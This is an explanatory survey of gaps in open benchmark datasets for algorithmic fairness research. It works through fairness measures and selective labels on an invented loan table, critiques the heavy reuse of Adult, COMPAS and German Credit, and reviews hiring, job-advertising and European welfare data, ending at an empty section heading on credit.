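# Gaps in open benchmark datasets for algorithmic fairness

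## What a fairness dataset must contain

Research on algorithmic fairness examines whether an automated system that scores loan applicants, screens job candidates or estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend treats some groups worse than others, and by how much. Researchers need records of who applied, what the system decided and what happened afterwards. Organisations that run such systems hold at least some of these records, but outsiders usually do not. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023) observe in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* that independent auditors typically lack the data on which developers trained or validated a model, and may have to run surveys, buy data or pay for access to the model. Much fairness research therefore relies on public datasets.

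People outside the organisation deploying an algorithm cannot test its fairness for decisions, settings or ideas of fairness that open datasets don't cover. Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, called for more open benchmark datasets in all three areas. Whether a dataset fills a gap depends on what it contains, and describing its contents requires a few definitions.

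### Terms

In its simplest form, a dataset is a table with one row per person and one column per variable. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) defines a benchmark as a combination of one or more datasets and a metric, adopted by a community of researchers as a shared framework for comparing methods. The metric sums up performance in a single score. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) widens the definition to cover tests that involve interaction with people. Benchmarking grew out of speech recognition and machine translation in the 1980s, when the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored contests in which all competitors trained on the same public data and a referee scored the entries.

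Such comparisons work only if everyone can get the data. Here, a dataset is open when anyone may obtain it. Le Quy and colleagues applied this rule strictly, excluding every dataset that was not available from a known repository such as the UCI Machine Learning Repository or Kaggle.

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, ethnic origin, religion or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination. The target is the true outcome that a model is built to predict, such as whether a borrower repays. The prediction is the model's estimate of the target, often a score that the lender turns into an approval or a refusal using a cut-off. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) uses A for the protected attribute, Y for the target, Ŷ for the prediction, and X for everything else on file, such as income and debts.

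A proxy is a variable that carries information about another one. Le Quy and colleagues give the example of the US zip code, which can stand in for race. Because of proxies, a lender that drops race from its model's inputs may still discriminate by race. Hardt and colleagues dismiss dropping race in this way, called "fairness through unawareness", as ineffective. Dropping race from a published dataset leaves the discrimination in place and makes it impossible to measure.

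### Three measures on one table of loans

Group fairness is the requirement that some rate be similar across groups. The oldest version in common use is statistical parity, also called demographic parity. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, describe it as the condition that the people who receive any given classification have the same demographics as the population. For loans, this means equal approval rates:

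P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

The vertical bar reads "given", and Ŷ = 1 stands for approval. Equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, makes the same comparison only among people who would in fact repay (Y = 1):

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

Each side of this equation is a true positive rate. Equalised odds is stricter because it also requires equal false positive rates, which here are the approval rates for people who would default (Y = 0).

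The table below holds invented figures for 200 applicants, with the outcome that each would have produced if the lender had granted the loan.

| Group | True outcome | Approved | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Would repay | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Men | Would default | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Women | Would repay | 56 | 24 | 80 |
| Women | Would default | 4 | 16 | 20 |

The lender approved 60 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women, so statistical parity holds exactly. Among those who would repay, it approved 48 of 60 men (80%) and 56 of 80 women (70%), so equal opportunity fails by ten percentage points. Among those who would default, it approved 12 of 40 men (30%) and 4 of 20 women (20%). Equalised odds therefore fails on both its conditions. Le Quy and colleagues add the two absolute gaps into a single figure, which here is 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 2.

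The women in this table are more likely to repay than the men, but the lender approves both groups at the same rate. Hardt and colleagues object to statistical parity for this reason, since it allows a lender to choose well in one group and badly in the other as long as the approval rates match. They add that the measure can rule out even a perfect model. A lender that correctly predicted every default would approve 60% of these men and 80% of these women, and would therefore violate statistical parity.

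### From the measure to the data

All three results come only from the eight counts in the table. Hardt and colleagues call such measures "oblivious" because they depend only on how prediction, protected attribute and outcome occur together, and not on income, debts or any other feature. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020) write more broadly in *Machine learning fairness notions* that most proposed notions are properties of the joint distribution of the features, the protected attribute, the outcome, the prediction and the score. A dataset therefore supports a test of a fairness notion only if it records all the variables that notion depends on for the same people, and covers enough people.

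If the loan table left out the applicants' sex, we would still know that 120 of the 200 were approved, but we couldn't compare men with women. If it left out only the true outcomes, we could still compute statistical parity, and the lender would look fair by that measure.

The realistic case lies in between, because a lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, a problem known as selective labels. Without the outcomes of the 80 refused applicants, the only people known to be creditworthy are 48 men and 56 women, all of them approved, so the true positive rate is 100% in both groups and the gap is zero. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that an equal-opportunity gap computed only on accepted people is always zero, whatever the true gap. Repayment rates among approved applicants can still be compared. Here, 80% of the men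 and 93% of the women repay, which is weak evidence that the lender holds women to a higher standard, because such rates also depend on how risk is distributed within each group.

Predicting the missing outcomes can distort the measured gap. Valdrighi and colleagues worked out that the distortion depends on each group's refusal rate and on the predictor's error among the people refused. In the loan table, 30% of the refused men and 60% of the refused women would have repaid. Suppose a predictor gives every refused applicant a 30% chance of repaying. The imputed data then contain 56 + 12 = 68 creditworthy women instead of 80, so their measured approval rate is 56 of 68, or 82%. The men's rate stays at 80%. Women therefore appear to have a small advantage, although they actually have a ten-point disadvantage.

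For the simplest case that involves a true outcome, with one protected attribute, one decision and one target, a dataset has to contain:

- the protected attribute of each person;
- the decision, or the features from which a model can compute one (a benchmark needs the features, because researchers train new models on it);
- the true outcome, for refused people as well as approved ones;
- enough people in each group.

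How many people are enough depends on the measure and on the size of the gap. Singh and colleagues give a formula for the total number, assuming the best split between two groups and a test of whether there is any gap at all:

n = [(z₁ + z₂)(σ₁ + σ₂) / τ]²

Here τ is the gap the auditor wants to detect, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the measure in the two groups. The z terms set the tolerated error and are 1.96 and 0.84 for a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a real gap. For the true positive rate (TPR), σ² equals TPR × (1 − TPR) divided by the share of the group that would repay. In the loan table, σ² is 0.516 for men and 0.512 for women, so detecting a ten-point gap requires roughly 830 applicants. The table has only 200, so its apparent gap in equal opportunity could be due to chance.

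Singh and colleagues' example compared white and Black people using an income-prediction model built from US census survey data. A nine-point gap in statistical parity needed 855 people, an eleven-point gap in the true positive rate needed 1,379, and a three-point gap in the true negative rate needed 6,540. Measures that use the outcome tend to need more records because only part of each group counts towards them.

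If a group is too small, no result about it can be conclusive. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculated that if a system refuses half of all applicants, at least nine members of a group of ten must be refused before the disparity is statistically significant. If the system refuses 90%, the disparity can be significant only if the group has at least 35 members and all of them are refused. Subgroups defined by several attributes, such as older women with a disability, quickly shrink to that minimum. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) reports the same difficulty with juvenile recidivism data, where uncertainty often prevented any conclusion about fairness, even after the researchers had dropped the smallest groups.

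### Four kinds of gap

Sometimes the variable a dataset needs does not exist anywhere. No lender knows whether the people it refused would have repaid, and it could find out only by granting some loans it would otherwise refuse. Hiring has a further problem, because the usual record is a manager's judgement rather than an observed fact. Makhlouf and colleagues point out that much depends on how the outcome is defined. "Admitted to college" has no true value apart from the admissions officer's opinion, while "graduated with high marks" does, though a researcher must wait some years for it and will see it only for students the college admitted.

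Some of the data needed to assess fairness exist but are closed to the public, and US mortgage lending is the clearest case. Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA), lenders report their applications to the government. The public file includes race, ethnicity, sex and the action taken, according to *lar data fields*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official description. This is enough to test for statistical parity by comparing approval rates between groups. *Counterfactual Fairness in Mortgage Lending via Matching and Randomization* (2021) covers about 3.2 million home-purchase applications from 2019, with approval rates of 89.8% for non-Hispanic white applicants and 76.7% for African-American applicants. Lenders also report the credit scores they relied on and the results of their automated underwriting systems, but the Bureau keeps both out of the public file (Federal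 Register, 2019). An outsider can therefore establish the 13-point gap but cannot check how much of it credit scores account for, or what the software recommended.

**Open data without protected attributes.** When a public file lacks attributes such as sex or ethnic origin, researchers sometimes use a substitute. Cavus and Yardimci (2026), in *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, used a public file of home-equity credit lines from the scoring company FICO and treated the age of the applicant's oldest credit account, split at 180 months, as the "protected" attribute. This may show something about how a method behaves, but it does not test for discrimination on any ground the law names. Guessing race from surnames and addresses comes closer to such a test, but the choice of proxy can still substantially change the estimated disparity, as Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026) note in *Effort-Centric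 Fairness in Lending Decisions*, drawing on earlier work on mortgage pricing.

Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) explain in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* that COMPAS, a dataset on defendants in Florida, uses rearrest as a stand-in for reoffending. Rearrest depends on where and whom the police choose to watch. This creates label bias, meaning that the recorded outcome misstates the true one by different amounts for different groups. A model can therefore have equal true positive rates across groups in the data but unequal rates in reality. Makhlouf and colleagues describe a similar fault in a US health-care system that predicted patients' future spending. Black patients had spent less on care than white patients, so they were sicker at the same score, and white patients got more of the extra help.

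When no trustworthy outcome exists, *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (2021) advises against measures that condition on the outcome and recommends the family that includes statistical parity. This advice is sensible but limited, because statistical parity was the only measure that detected no problem in the loan table.

A single dataset can have several of these defects. Fabris and colleagues document that German Credit, a widely used set of 1,000 bank loans from the 1970s, contains only people who received a loan. Their sex cannot be recovered from the data because one code covers both single men and several categories of women. The dataset is also small. When Cavus and Yardimci set aside a quarter of their 800 records for testing, the test set contained 14 adverse decisions for one group and 22 for the other.

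## The datasets most studies reuse

German Credit, despite its defects, is one of the three datasets that fairness researchers use most. The other two are COMPAS and Adult, a table of US survey answers about income. Much of what researchers know about making models fairer comes from tests on these three and about a dozen similar tables.

### Fifteen public tables

Le Quy and colleagues searched Google Scholar for "fairness datasets" and related terms. They kept only open-access tabular datasets that at least three fairness papers had used, and they counted only papers that were well cited or had appeared in ranked venues. These rules favor popular datasets. Even a better dataset would have failed the three-paper rule if it had been published the year before the survey, so the survey discusses a few newer datasets separately.

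Fifteen tables met the survey's criteria. The survey classifies six under finance, four under education, three under criminology, and one each under healthcare and society. The tables are less varied than this list suggests. COMPAS and a Portuguese school dataset each supply two of the fifteen, and Adult and a second income table both come from the US Current Population Survey. Only two of the six finance tables, German Credit and a file of Taiwanese credit-card customers, are about credit. The others concern income, occupation, and which customers of a Portuguese bank would take out a term deposit.

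The data are also old. The records date from 1973 to 2014, and the data were already about 20 years old on average when Le Quy and colleagues wrote.

The same simple model, a logistic regression, was trained on every table to give later researchers a baseline. On three of them (credit-card customers, diabetic patients, and students at the Open University in England), the model scored zero for both statistical parity and equalised odds, meaning that it showed no gap between groups on either measure. But it was useless, because it predicted that no cardholder would default, no patient would return to hospital within 30 days and every student would pass. On a fourth table, of 118 candidates for promotion, the model was right every time, because everyone with a combined exam mark of 70 or more had won promotion. A different cut-off or a better model might make more useful predictions on the first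 three tables, but a researcher who looked only at the fairness scores would have mistaken these results for success.

In calling for new datasets, Le Quy and colleagues named what these should cover:

- more application domains, from education and healthcare to recruitment and logistics;
- more contexts, such as different places and times;
- more notions of fairness, including multi-discrimination (involving more than one protected attribute), temporal fairness (judged over a period) and distributional fairness (judged on the whole spread of scores or benefits).

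### How three datasets became the standard

Fabris and colleagues documented 226 datasets used in 558 articles on fairness, published between 2014 and June 2021 at seven major conferences and more than twenty workshops. Over 100 of the datasets appeared in only one article each, while Adult appeared in 118, COMPAS in 81 and German Credit in 35.

They think the three datasets probably owe their position to early papers on discrimination in data mining and, for COMPAS, to a widely read 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica. After that, researchers had a reason to test new methods on the same data as earlier ones, and each new paper strengthened the habit. The three also have merits. They come from actual human processes, they record protected attributes, and their outcomes differ between groups, so there is a disparity to work on. Using them also shows reviewers that nobody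 made up the data to suit the method.

Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker extracted Adult from the March 1994 Current Population Survey and gave it to the UCI repository in 1996. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, which Fabris and colleagues call contrived because such a prediction has little social use. Unlike the loan table, which had a column for approvals and refusals, Adult records no decisions, so researchers have only their own models' predictions to study.

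The $50,000 income threshold is arbitrary, and both accuracy and fairness results are very sensitive to it. According to *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), 30.4% of the men in Adult and 10.9% of the women are above the threshold. A perfect predictor would therefore violate statistical parity by 19.5 percentage points. The gap would be zero if the threshold were low enough that everyone cleared it or high enough that nobody did. The size of the disparity that a method "removes" from Adult therefore depends partly on a threshold chosen in the 1990s.

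Adult has smaller faults too. About 7% of the records have missing values, respondents in household surveys tend to under-report their income, and the file caps capital gains at $99,999 to protect the identities of wealthy people.

### COMPAS and label bias

The COMPAS dataset is named after a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. ProPublica built the dataset to audit the tool, combining court, jail and prison records for people the tool had scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. Unlike Adult, it concerns a real prediction with serious consequences. Its main weakness is label bias in the outcome column, which records whether police booked a defendant into jail for a new offence within two years.

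That column is biased if the police are more likely to catch reoffenders in one group than in another:

P(rearrested | reoffended, A = 0) ≠ P(rearrested | reoffended, A = 1)

The invented figures below show how this affects a fairness test. In each of two areas, 100 people reoffend, but the police patrol one much more heavily.

| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 100 | 100 |
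| Rearrested | 80 | 40 |
| Rearrested and rated high risk | 56 | 28 |
| Not rearrested but rated high risk | 4 | 12 |

In the recorded data, the model rates 56 of 80 reoffenders as high risk in the first area and 28 of 40 in the second. Both rates are 70%, so equal opportunity holds. Among everyone who actually reoffended, the rates are 60% and 40%. A researcher with only the recorded data cannot discover this 20-point gap, because the data omit offences that the police missed. Collecting more records of the same kind would not reveal it.

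Fairness measures that condition on the recorded outcome inherit any bias in it. Weerts, Pfisterer and colleagues (2023) point out in *Can Fairness be Automated?* that anyone who optimises a model for equalised odds implicitly assumes that any bias in the data should remain. In COMPAS, the inputs have the same weakness as the outcome, because a defendant's criminal history also depends on past policing.

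The COMPAS file also needs much cleaning. Fabris and colleagues list clerical errors, redundant variables, many missing values and recidivism rates that depend spuriously on time. It is also unclear which defendants were in jail before trial, where they had less opportunity to reoffend. ProPublica's cleaning steps do not fix all of these problems, and researchers have no agreed procedure for the rest. Even so, *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025), which tests a method on COMPAS, Adult and three other datasets, describes all five as needing no further cleaning for fairness research.

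### German Credit and the missing variable

The bank that supplied German Credit wanted to study computer-assisted lending, so the task is realistic. The sample is less realistic because it leaves out everyone the bank refused and has a higher share of bad loans than the bank's real portfolio. The compilers included more bad loans to bring the two outcomes closer to balance. The UCI repository's documentation also contained several errors. For example, it reversed the code for foreign workers, so fewer than 5% of the borrowers appeared to be German.

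The error that matters most for fairness is in the variable that combines sex and marital status. The documentation presented each of its values as either all male or all female, but one value mixes men and women. A corrected version of the dataset came out in 2019 with a report explaining the mistake, but researchers went on using the old reading. In their survey, Le Quy and colleagues counted 690 men and 310 women in German Credit and reported that 35.2% of the women and 27.7% of the men were bad customers. Fabris and colleagues cite that survey among the works that repeat the error, and consider experiments on sex in German Credit "noisy at best".

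*How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) continues the practice, turning rows of German Credit into questions for language models and comparing male with female applicants. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing age groups, which the data support. *Representation Fidelity* (2026) builds on German Credit to check whether the data about a person match that person's description of themselves. It argues that the age of the loans and the surplus of bad ones matter less for this purpose than for credit scoring.

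### Testing the same methods on 44 datasets

Reusing a few old datasets would do little harm if methods for reducing unfairness behaved alike on all data. Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in *Bias Begins with Data*, using a new collection called FairGround. They started from the tabular datasets in the earlier catalogue by Fabris and colleagues and added newer ones from the American Community Survey (ACS), a large annual survey by the US Census Bureau. They had to leave out 11 datasets because access was closed or restricted. FairGround contains 44 datasets, counting each version separately (the bank marketing data alone have four). These come from about 22 sources, three of them synthetic.

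The researchers then paired each dataset with its protected attributes and called each pairing a scenario. If a dataset had fewer than four protected attributes, they used each one alone and each pair combined, so a dataset with sex, race and age gives six scenarios. With four or more, they used only single attributes. This produced 136 scenarios in total. Because some of the methods accept only yes-or-no variables, they reduced every outcome to two values and every protected attribute to a majority group and a minority group.

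They ran seven methods and a baseline, a logistic regression with no fairness correction, on each of the 136 scenarios. They repeated this with five random seeds, each of which split the data differently into training and test sets, for a total of 136 × 8 × 5 = 5,440 models. For each model they computed two measures of accuracy and two of fairness, then subtracted the baseline's score to isolate the effect of the method. One fairness measure was statistical parity. They call the other "equalised odds difference", but the formula they print compares only true positive rates and so measures equal opportunity.

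Many of the corrections did almost nothing, changing a score by no more than 0.01 in either direction. Where they did have an effect, gains in fairness often came with a loss of accuracy. The ranking of the methods varied considerably from one scenario to the next. Three methods tended to do well:

- Learning Fair Representations, which re-encodes the data so as to hide group membership;
- Grid Search Reduction, which trains many models with different penalties for unfairness and picks among them;
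- Adversarial Debiasing, which trains a model against a second one that tries to guess the protected attribute from its predictions.

None of the three was consistently best, and Learning Fair Representations sometimes failed to produce a usable model at all.

To explain these differences, Simson and colleagues trained further models to predict each method's effect from properties of the dataset alone. One property, how well the remaining columns predict the protected attribute, mattered for all seven methods. Columns that predict it act as proxies, and their strength varies. Zip code and occupation, for example, might nearly give away a person's race in one dataset and reveal little about it in another. The difference in outcome rates between groups mattered a lot for some methods and hardly at all for others. For Adversarial Debiasing, the share of yes-or-no and whole-number columns mattered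 more than the strength of the proxies, which suggests that its results depend partly on how someone formatted the data.

The researchers also checked what a study would have missed by using only Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. Across the full corpus, every method performed best on at least one dataset.

| Method | Where it acts | Ever best on Adult, COMPAS or German Credit? |
|---|---|---|
| Learning Fair Representations | Training data | Yes |
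| Disparate Impact Remover | Training data | No |
| Grid Search Reduction | Training | Yes |
| Adversarial Debiasing | Training | Yes |
| Meta-Algorithm | Training | Yes |
| GerryFair | Training | No |
| Group-specific thresholds | Finished model's output | No |

A researcher who chose among the seven methods using only the usual three datasets would have discarded three methods that win on other datasets. This is partly because three datasets leave room for fewer winners than 44. But every method had a win on at least one of the two fairness measures in a collection of only five datasets, which the researchers had picked for their diversity. They used results from the same experiment to pick those five, so the comparison is somewhat biased in their collection's favor.

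Their selection procedure adds scenarios one at a time, each time taking the one on which the methods' effects correlate least with those in the scenarios already chosen, and stops when the average correlation is no longer below zero. The resulting 22 scenarios include three versions of COMPAS and three of German Credit, but not Adult, the most popular dataset. The German Credit versions may have qualified partly by chance, because results from 1,000 loans are noisy and the noise doesn't correlate with results from other scenarios.

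The corpus shows broadly how unstable the rankings are, but it is weaker evidence about any single method. Simson and colleagues call their results illustrative. The 136 scenarios come from far fewer sources, and reducing every group to a majority and a minority removes differences that may matter in practice.

In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested a method that sets a separate cut-off for each group in eight evaluations, ranging from criminal justice to farm lending. The method reduced the gap in statistical parity in 9 of the 14 cases where the gap had been above 20 percentage points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where it had been below five points. All five failures among the large gaps reversed when Narla either ignored very small groups or chose the cut-offs on separate data, so some of the apparent differences between datasets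 are measurement problems.

Narla tried to cover a broad range of data but used the same file in two of the eight evaluations because the download for one law-school dataset failed. The two lending evaluations used income band and type of business in place of a protected attribute.

*FairSelect* (2026), which tested methods one at a time and in combination, reports that only a minority of single-method runs improved fairness and that many had no benefit or widened the gaps between subgroups. The outcome depended on the particular combination of method, model, data and source of bias. A good result on Adult is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on a bank's loan applications or a hospital's patients.

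### Which datasets researchers use now

*A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 2025) has the most recent count. It covers 95 software engineering studies, and its search was last updated in September 2025. The table shows its figures beside the earlier ones.

| Dataset | Fabris and colleagues (558 articles, 2014 to June 2021) | Nepomuceno and Petrillo (95 studies, to September 2025) |
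|---|---|---|
| Adult | 118 | 48 |
| COMPAS | 81 | 30 |
| German Credit | 35 | 37 |
| Bank Marketing | 19 | 27 |
| Credit card default | 11 | 18 |

We can't read the two columns as a trend because the first covers a wider field, including work on images and text, while the second covers only papers that mention both software and fairness. Half of these software studies used Adult, and German Credit, with its unusable sex variable, was the second most used.

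Papers from 2026 follow the same pattern in newer kinds of research. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls Adult and COMPAS "canonical" benchmarks. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) tests ways of reducing bias on Adult, COMPAS and a credit dataset, and *FairRF* (2026) uses Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, Bank Marketing and a US medical survey. *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) uses Adult to examine programs that language models write. The hiring audit in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* uses Adult and COMPAS, although neither contains hiring decisions.

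Two papers that name the same dataset may not use the same data. Adult has 48,842 records. Le Quy and colleagues used 45,222 of them after dropping those with missing values, *Privacy Cost as Equity Input* (2026) used 46,033, and the study of generated code used 26,904 after deleting duplicates. Papers also define the groups they compare differently. Le Quy and colleagues compare people aged 25 to 60 in Adult with everyone younger or older, while the hiring audit divides them at 40. In COMPAS, *Privacy Cost as Equity Input* compares African-American defendants with all others, and *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* compares them only with white defendants. These differences weaken the main argument for using an old benchmark, which is that results are comparable.

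Newer data are gradually coming into use. In 2021 Frances Ding and colleagues published a set of prediction tasks based on the American Community Survey, meant to replace Adult. They cover far more people and more recent years, and add tasks on employment, health insurance, moving house and commuting. *Privacy Cost as Equity Input* uses the income task alongside Adult and COMPAS. *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks* (2026) uses the income task instead of Adult but keeps COMPAS and German Credit. In both papers the task is still to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, but with data from 2018.

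*Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) replaces the old benchmarks entirely with three US surveys from 2023, on drug use, health and earnings. The surveys are large and nationally representative but, like Adult, they record people's circumstances, not decisions by lenders, employers or courts.

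## Application areas without open data on real decisions

A survey can show that women earn less than men, but not whether an employer's software passed over a particular woman. Researchers need records of decisions to study that, and they appear to have many. The 226 datasets in the catalogue by Fabris and colleagues come from criminal justice, education, medicine, hiring, lending, social work, transport and many other areas.

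Much of this variety does not help researchers study real decisions. Some of the datasets have nothing to do with decisions about people, such as the iris flower measurements, a dataset about sushi and the works of Shakespeare, which the catalogue includes because fairness papers had used them. The economics datasets are mostly census data about wealth, like Adult. Communities and Crime, which 26 of the surveyed articles use, describes whole communities, so it contains no court decisions about individuals. Some of the datasets are also not public. FairGround, the newer corpus of 44 open datasets, is concentrated in a few areas. Simson and colleagues report that economics and law each supply 23.4% of it, finance 12.7% and education 10.7%, which leaves about 30% for healthcare and everything else.

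We can consider an area covered if an open dataset records, for the same people, the decision made about them, what happened to them afterwards, and their protected attributes. COMPAS comes close because it has a risk score, later arrests and race for each defendant, although label bias affects the arrests. Most other areas have no open dataset that meets these criteria as well as COMPAS does.

### Recruitment and job advertising

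Researchers have published a good deal of hiring data since 2024, but very little of it shows what an employer decided. In *Synthetic CVs To Build and Test Fairness-Aware Hiring Tools*, Saldivar, Gatzioura and Castillo (2025) compared nine collections of CVs and short biographies. Six were unavailable, one was available on request and two were public. Neither public collection shows who got an interview or a job. One contains 230,000 real CVs from Djinni, a Ukrainian IT job site, and some mention the candidate's age, gender, religion, or marital or military status. The other comes from the CV site LiveCareer and has no demographic data.

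To build a dataset, Saldivar and colleagues asked people in Europe between June 2023 and May 2024 to donate anonymous CVs and state their age, gender, religion, origin and any disability. They received 1,211 usable CVs and modelled 1,730 synthetic ones on them. The donors were roughly representative of the European workforce in age and gender, but 78% of the donations were in Spanish, and office occupations were overrepresented. Only 84 donors reported a disability, too few to measure anything but a large gap. The synthetic CVs are useful for testing whether a ranking tool puts some groups lower than others, but they cannot show how employers behave because no employer has considered these candidates.

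Another approach takes real CVs and varies the apparent identity of the candidate. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) uses 572 CVs without names from 11 occupations, scores each against a job description, and adds names that suggest a particular ethnicity or origin. All versions of a CV get names of the same gender, so gender cannot explain a difference between ethnic groups. Since only the name changes, a consistent difference in scores must come from the name. This is strong evidence about the model under test, but the data contain only the model's decisions, with no decisions by employers and no later outcomes.

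Employment datasets are also less useful than their titles suggest. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) shortlists six open ones for research on fairness in hiring. One is Utrecht Fairness Recruitment, but three others cover promotions, employee satisfaction and staff retention (IBM HR Analytics). These three describe people who already have a job, so they leave out rejected applicants.

Records of real hiring decisions exist. Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, matches job seekers with vacancies. Its staff search a commercial platform, TalentClue, for candidates and send the employer a shortlist. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy from 2017 to 2022. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But for jobs paying €15,000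 to €24,000, staff shortlisted 7.43% of the women and 9.45% of the men. For full-time jobs, they shortlisted 9.00% of the women and 11.87% of the men.

None of the open CV collections could have revealed this, because they have no shortlists. Even so, the auditor's data had serious gaps:

- They contained no qualifications, skills or work experience, so the audit could not check whether these explained the differences.
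- Gender was missing from 24% of the records and country of origin from 14.5%.
- Nobody keeps a record of the candidates whom the platform's search leaves out.
- The agency does not systematically collect what employers do with a shortlist.

The data also contained nobody aged 55 or over, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. Galdón-Clavell could not tell whether older people had not registered, searches had excluded them, or someone had removed them from the data.

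The audit mentions no release of the records. If Barcelona published them, researchers would have the shortlisting decisions, but not the employers' decisions or any information on how well the people hired did their jobs. Some recruitment data are therefore closed, and some do not exist because nobody collects them.

Job advertising does have a large open dataset from a working system. *FairJob* (Vladimirova, Diemert and Pavone, 2024) released 1,072,226 rows from a five-month campaign run by the advertising company Criteo. Each row describes a job advertisement that the system showed to a user, whether the job was senior, and whether the user clicked. Researchers can therefore study a real decision and the user's response to it, though a click does not show whether the user got the job.

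FairJob's weak point is its protected attribute, gender, which Criteo did not know and the researchers inferred from users' shopping. They could label about 40% of products as men's or women's, and they gave each user the gender of the products that the user mostly looked at. A woman who shops mainly for her husband and sons would count as a man. Vladimirova and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot readily check how often the proxy is wrong, so a gap measured on FairJob is a gap between users with different shopping habits, not necessarily between men and women.

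Criteo removed the feature names from the release and scrambled the values for confidentiality, so researchers cannot tell which feature drives a disparity. It also sampled the rows unevenly to hide business figures. Users clicked on fewer than 0.7% of the advertisements, which makes it hard to tell a good model from a useless one. A dummy model that had learned nothing scored perfectly on statistical parity. Its usefulness score, which rewards ranking clicked advertisements highly, was 0.01009, compared with 0.01037 for the best trained model.

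### Welfare and public services

Some of the most detailed public evidence about real decisions comes from European welfare agencies, largely because journalists requested it. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports (2023) sent more than 100 freedom-of-information requests across a dozen countries for the data, models and code behind systems that flag benefit claimants for investigation, and the material it received varied greatly.

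Sweden's data come closest to passing the test. The Social Insurance Agency used a model to pick which claims to check for a benefit for parents who stay at home with a sick child. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* covers 6,129 people whom the agency investigated in 2017 and whether the agency found a mistake in each person's claim. The model had picked 5,082 of them, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random.

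The random cases are the most valuable part because they show how common mistakes are among all claimants, including those the model would not have selected. In the random sample, women made no more mistakes than men, yet the model selected women at more than 1.5 times the rate of men. Among people whose claims were correct, it selected women at more than 1.7 times the rate of men.

Lighthouse Reports published these data, so anyone can repeat the calculation. But the data are split into five files, one each for gender, birth abroad, foreign background, income and education, and nobody can link a person's records across them. The agency also refused to disclose the model's variables. Researchers can therefore audit this model but can't train another on the same claimants, so the files do not work as a benchmark. According to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’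 AI model*, the agency dropped the model while the data protection authority was inspecting it in 2025.

Amsterdam built a model to flag welfare applications that deserved investigation, and released counts of the model's results instead of individual records. The city gave Lighthouse Reports the numbers of correct and incorrect flags for applicants grouped in eight ways, such as by gender, citizenship and parenthood. The counts cover three datasets, before and after the city tried to remove bias from the model, and are enough to calculate several fairness measures. For the original model, Dutch and non-Dutch applicants compare as follows.

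| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse in the first three rows, and Dutch applicants fare worse in the last. With data for only one of these measures, researchers would have reached a one-sided conclusion. But they cannot use the counts to study subgroups such as non-Dutch mothers, or to train a different model. The counts also depend on whether city staff judged an application worth investigating, a label the city admitted was open to subjective interpretation.

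In Rotterdam, Lighthouse Reports had unusual access to a fraud-prediction model with 315 input variables. The city handed over the model and the code, and accidentally released real training records inside a file of charts, but it withheld the column showing who had committed fraud. Without that column, the journalists could establish that women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be flagged, but not whether the model made more mistakes about women. They decided to delete the records after publication, so other researchers cannot use them.

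The Rotterdam records would have made a poor benchmark in any case. About half of the people in them had broken the rules, compared with about 21% in a random sample of the city's welfare recipients. Only 52 were under 27, whereas a representative file would have had about 880. Age was the most important variable in the model, so the model had learned its most influential pattern from data with very few young people.

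Other agencies release conclusions without the underlying data. Computer Weekly reports that in February 2024 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions assessed a model that selects benefit claims for investigation. The department found statistically significant disparities for every protected characteristic it analysed, including age, disability, marital status and nationality. Campaigners obtained the assessment through a freedom-of-information request. The assessment shows that the department holds at least some of the data needed for such a test, but outsiders cannot check its calculations.

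### Credit and the problem of selective labels

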